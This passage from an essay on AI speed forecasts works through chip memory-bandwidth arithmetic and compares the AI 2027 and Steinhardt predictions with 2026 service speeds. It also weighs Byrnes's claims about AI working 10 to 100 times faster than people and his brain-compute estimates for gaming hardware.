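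These averages lie between two extremes for the same hardware. The forecast assumes 1,000 specialised chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, and a model with 10 trillion weights stored in 4 bits. If every chip runs its own copy of the model with a batch of 440, each chip reads about 16 terabytes per step, so 440,000 agents run at 45 tokens a second. If ten chips share each copy and serve a batch of only 10, they read 5.3 terabytes per step between them, and 1,000 agents run at 1,350 tokens a second. The second arrangement makes each agent 30 times as fast but cuts total output about fifteenfold, whereas Steinhardt's rule would predict only a 5.5-fold cut.

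The faster figure assumes that chips exchange results instantly. The model has 250 layers. If each layer needed three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds each, as in LIMINAL's larger groups, the exchanges would add 1.1 milliseconds to each token and lower the top speed from 1,350 tokens a second to about 540. That is still above the 430 that AI 2027 assumes for the end of 2027.

The table puts the forecasts beside speeds in 2026, as multiples of clipped inner speech.

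| Forecast or service | Tokens a second | Multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt for 2030, lower quartile | 4 | 0.5 |
| Steinhardt for 2030, median | 42 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | 7 |
| Steinhardt for 2030, upper quartile | 169 | 20 |
| AI 2027, first quarter of 2027 | 230 | 27 |
| AI 2027, last quarter of 2027 | 430 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 89 |
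| Xiaomi UltraSpeed | over 1,000 | over 118 |
| Steinhardt, at five times the price | about 1,050 | 125 |

The first of AI 2027's dates is weeks away. Standard services run far below 230 tokens a second, while the fastest paid modes run well above 430. These speeds don't show whether the forecast is right, because it concerns the average speed of hundreds of thousands of agents inside one company, and companies don't publish their internal speeds.

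*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If the same delay applied to speed, the figure for early 2027 would arrive in early 2028. But that grade covers progress in 2025 and combines many measures, so it is weak evidence about tokens per second.

### Byrnes's expectation

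In the discussion under Erdil's post, Byrnes expected that AI will someday think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than people. He was describing whole jobs rather than token rates. His example was a company founder, who has to look up tax law, write a job advertisement, find an office and redesign a product after early feedback. Byrnes expected AI to do each of these tasks at least as well as the best human founder working remotely, and 10 to 100 times faster except when waiting for other people. He added that this was "definitely not yet" possible and might take decades.

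Erdil found the claim too vague but would probably agree that, for any task, some AI system with enough computing power could be 10 to 100 times faster than people. Barnett expected AI to have a smaller speed advantage on the most complex decisions.

Parts of Byrnes's expectation can be tested now. The office agents that finished tasks 8.5 times as fast as freelancers were just below his range, and Claude's twentyfold speed advantage in programming a robot dog was within it. Both results leave out tasks that the AI systems failed. The whole claim can't be tested yet, because nobody has timed an AI system and an equally good founder on the entire job. It also has no deadline, so slow progress can't refute it.

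Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from early 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming computer sold in 2033 could run such a system at at least a fifth of human speed. Both forecasts assume that researchers know how to build the system and have spent about three years making it efficient, so nobody can test them until that happens.

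His estimate starts from the brain, which he thinks needs at most $10^{14}$ FLOP a second. The card performs about $8 \times 10^{13}$. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. After a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his odds. That much data wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so the change seems more important than he allows.

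A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argued that the post had overlooked the memory bandwidth needed to run a brain-like network on a graphics card. The card would have to read about a byte from memory for every operation, or $10^{14}$ bytes a second, but it can read only $10^{12}$. On this estimate, one brain-sized model would need 100 such cards to run at human speed. A gaming computer could not run the model at that speed, but a data centre could easily supply the cards.
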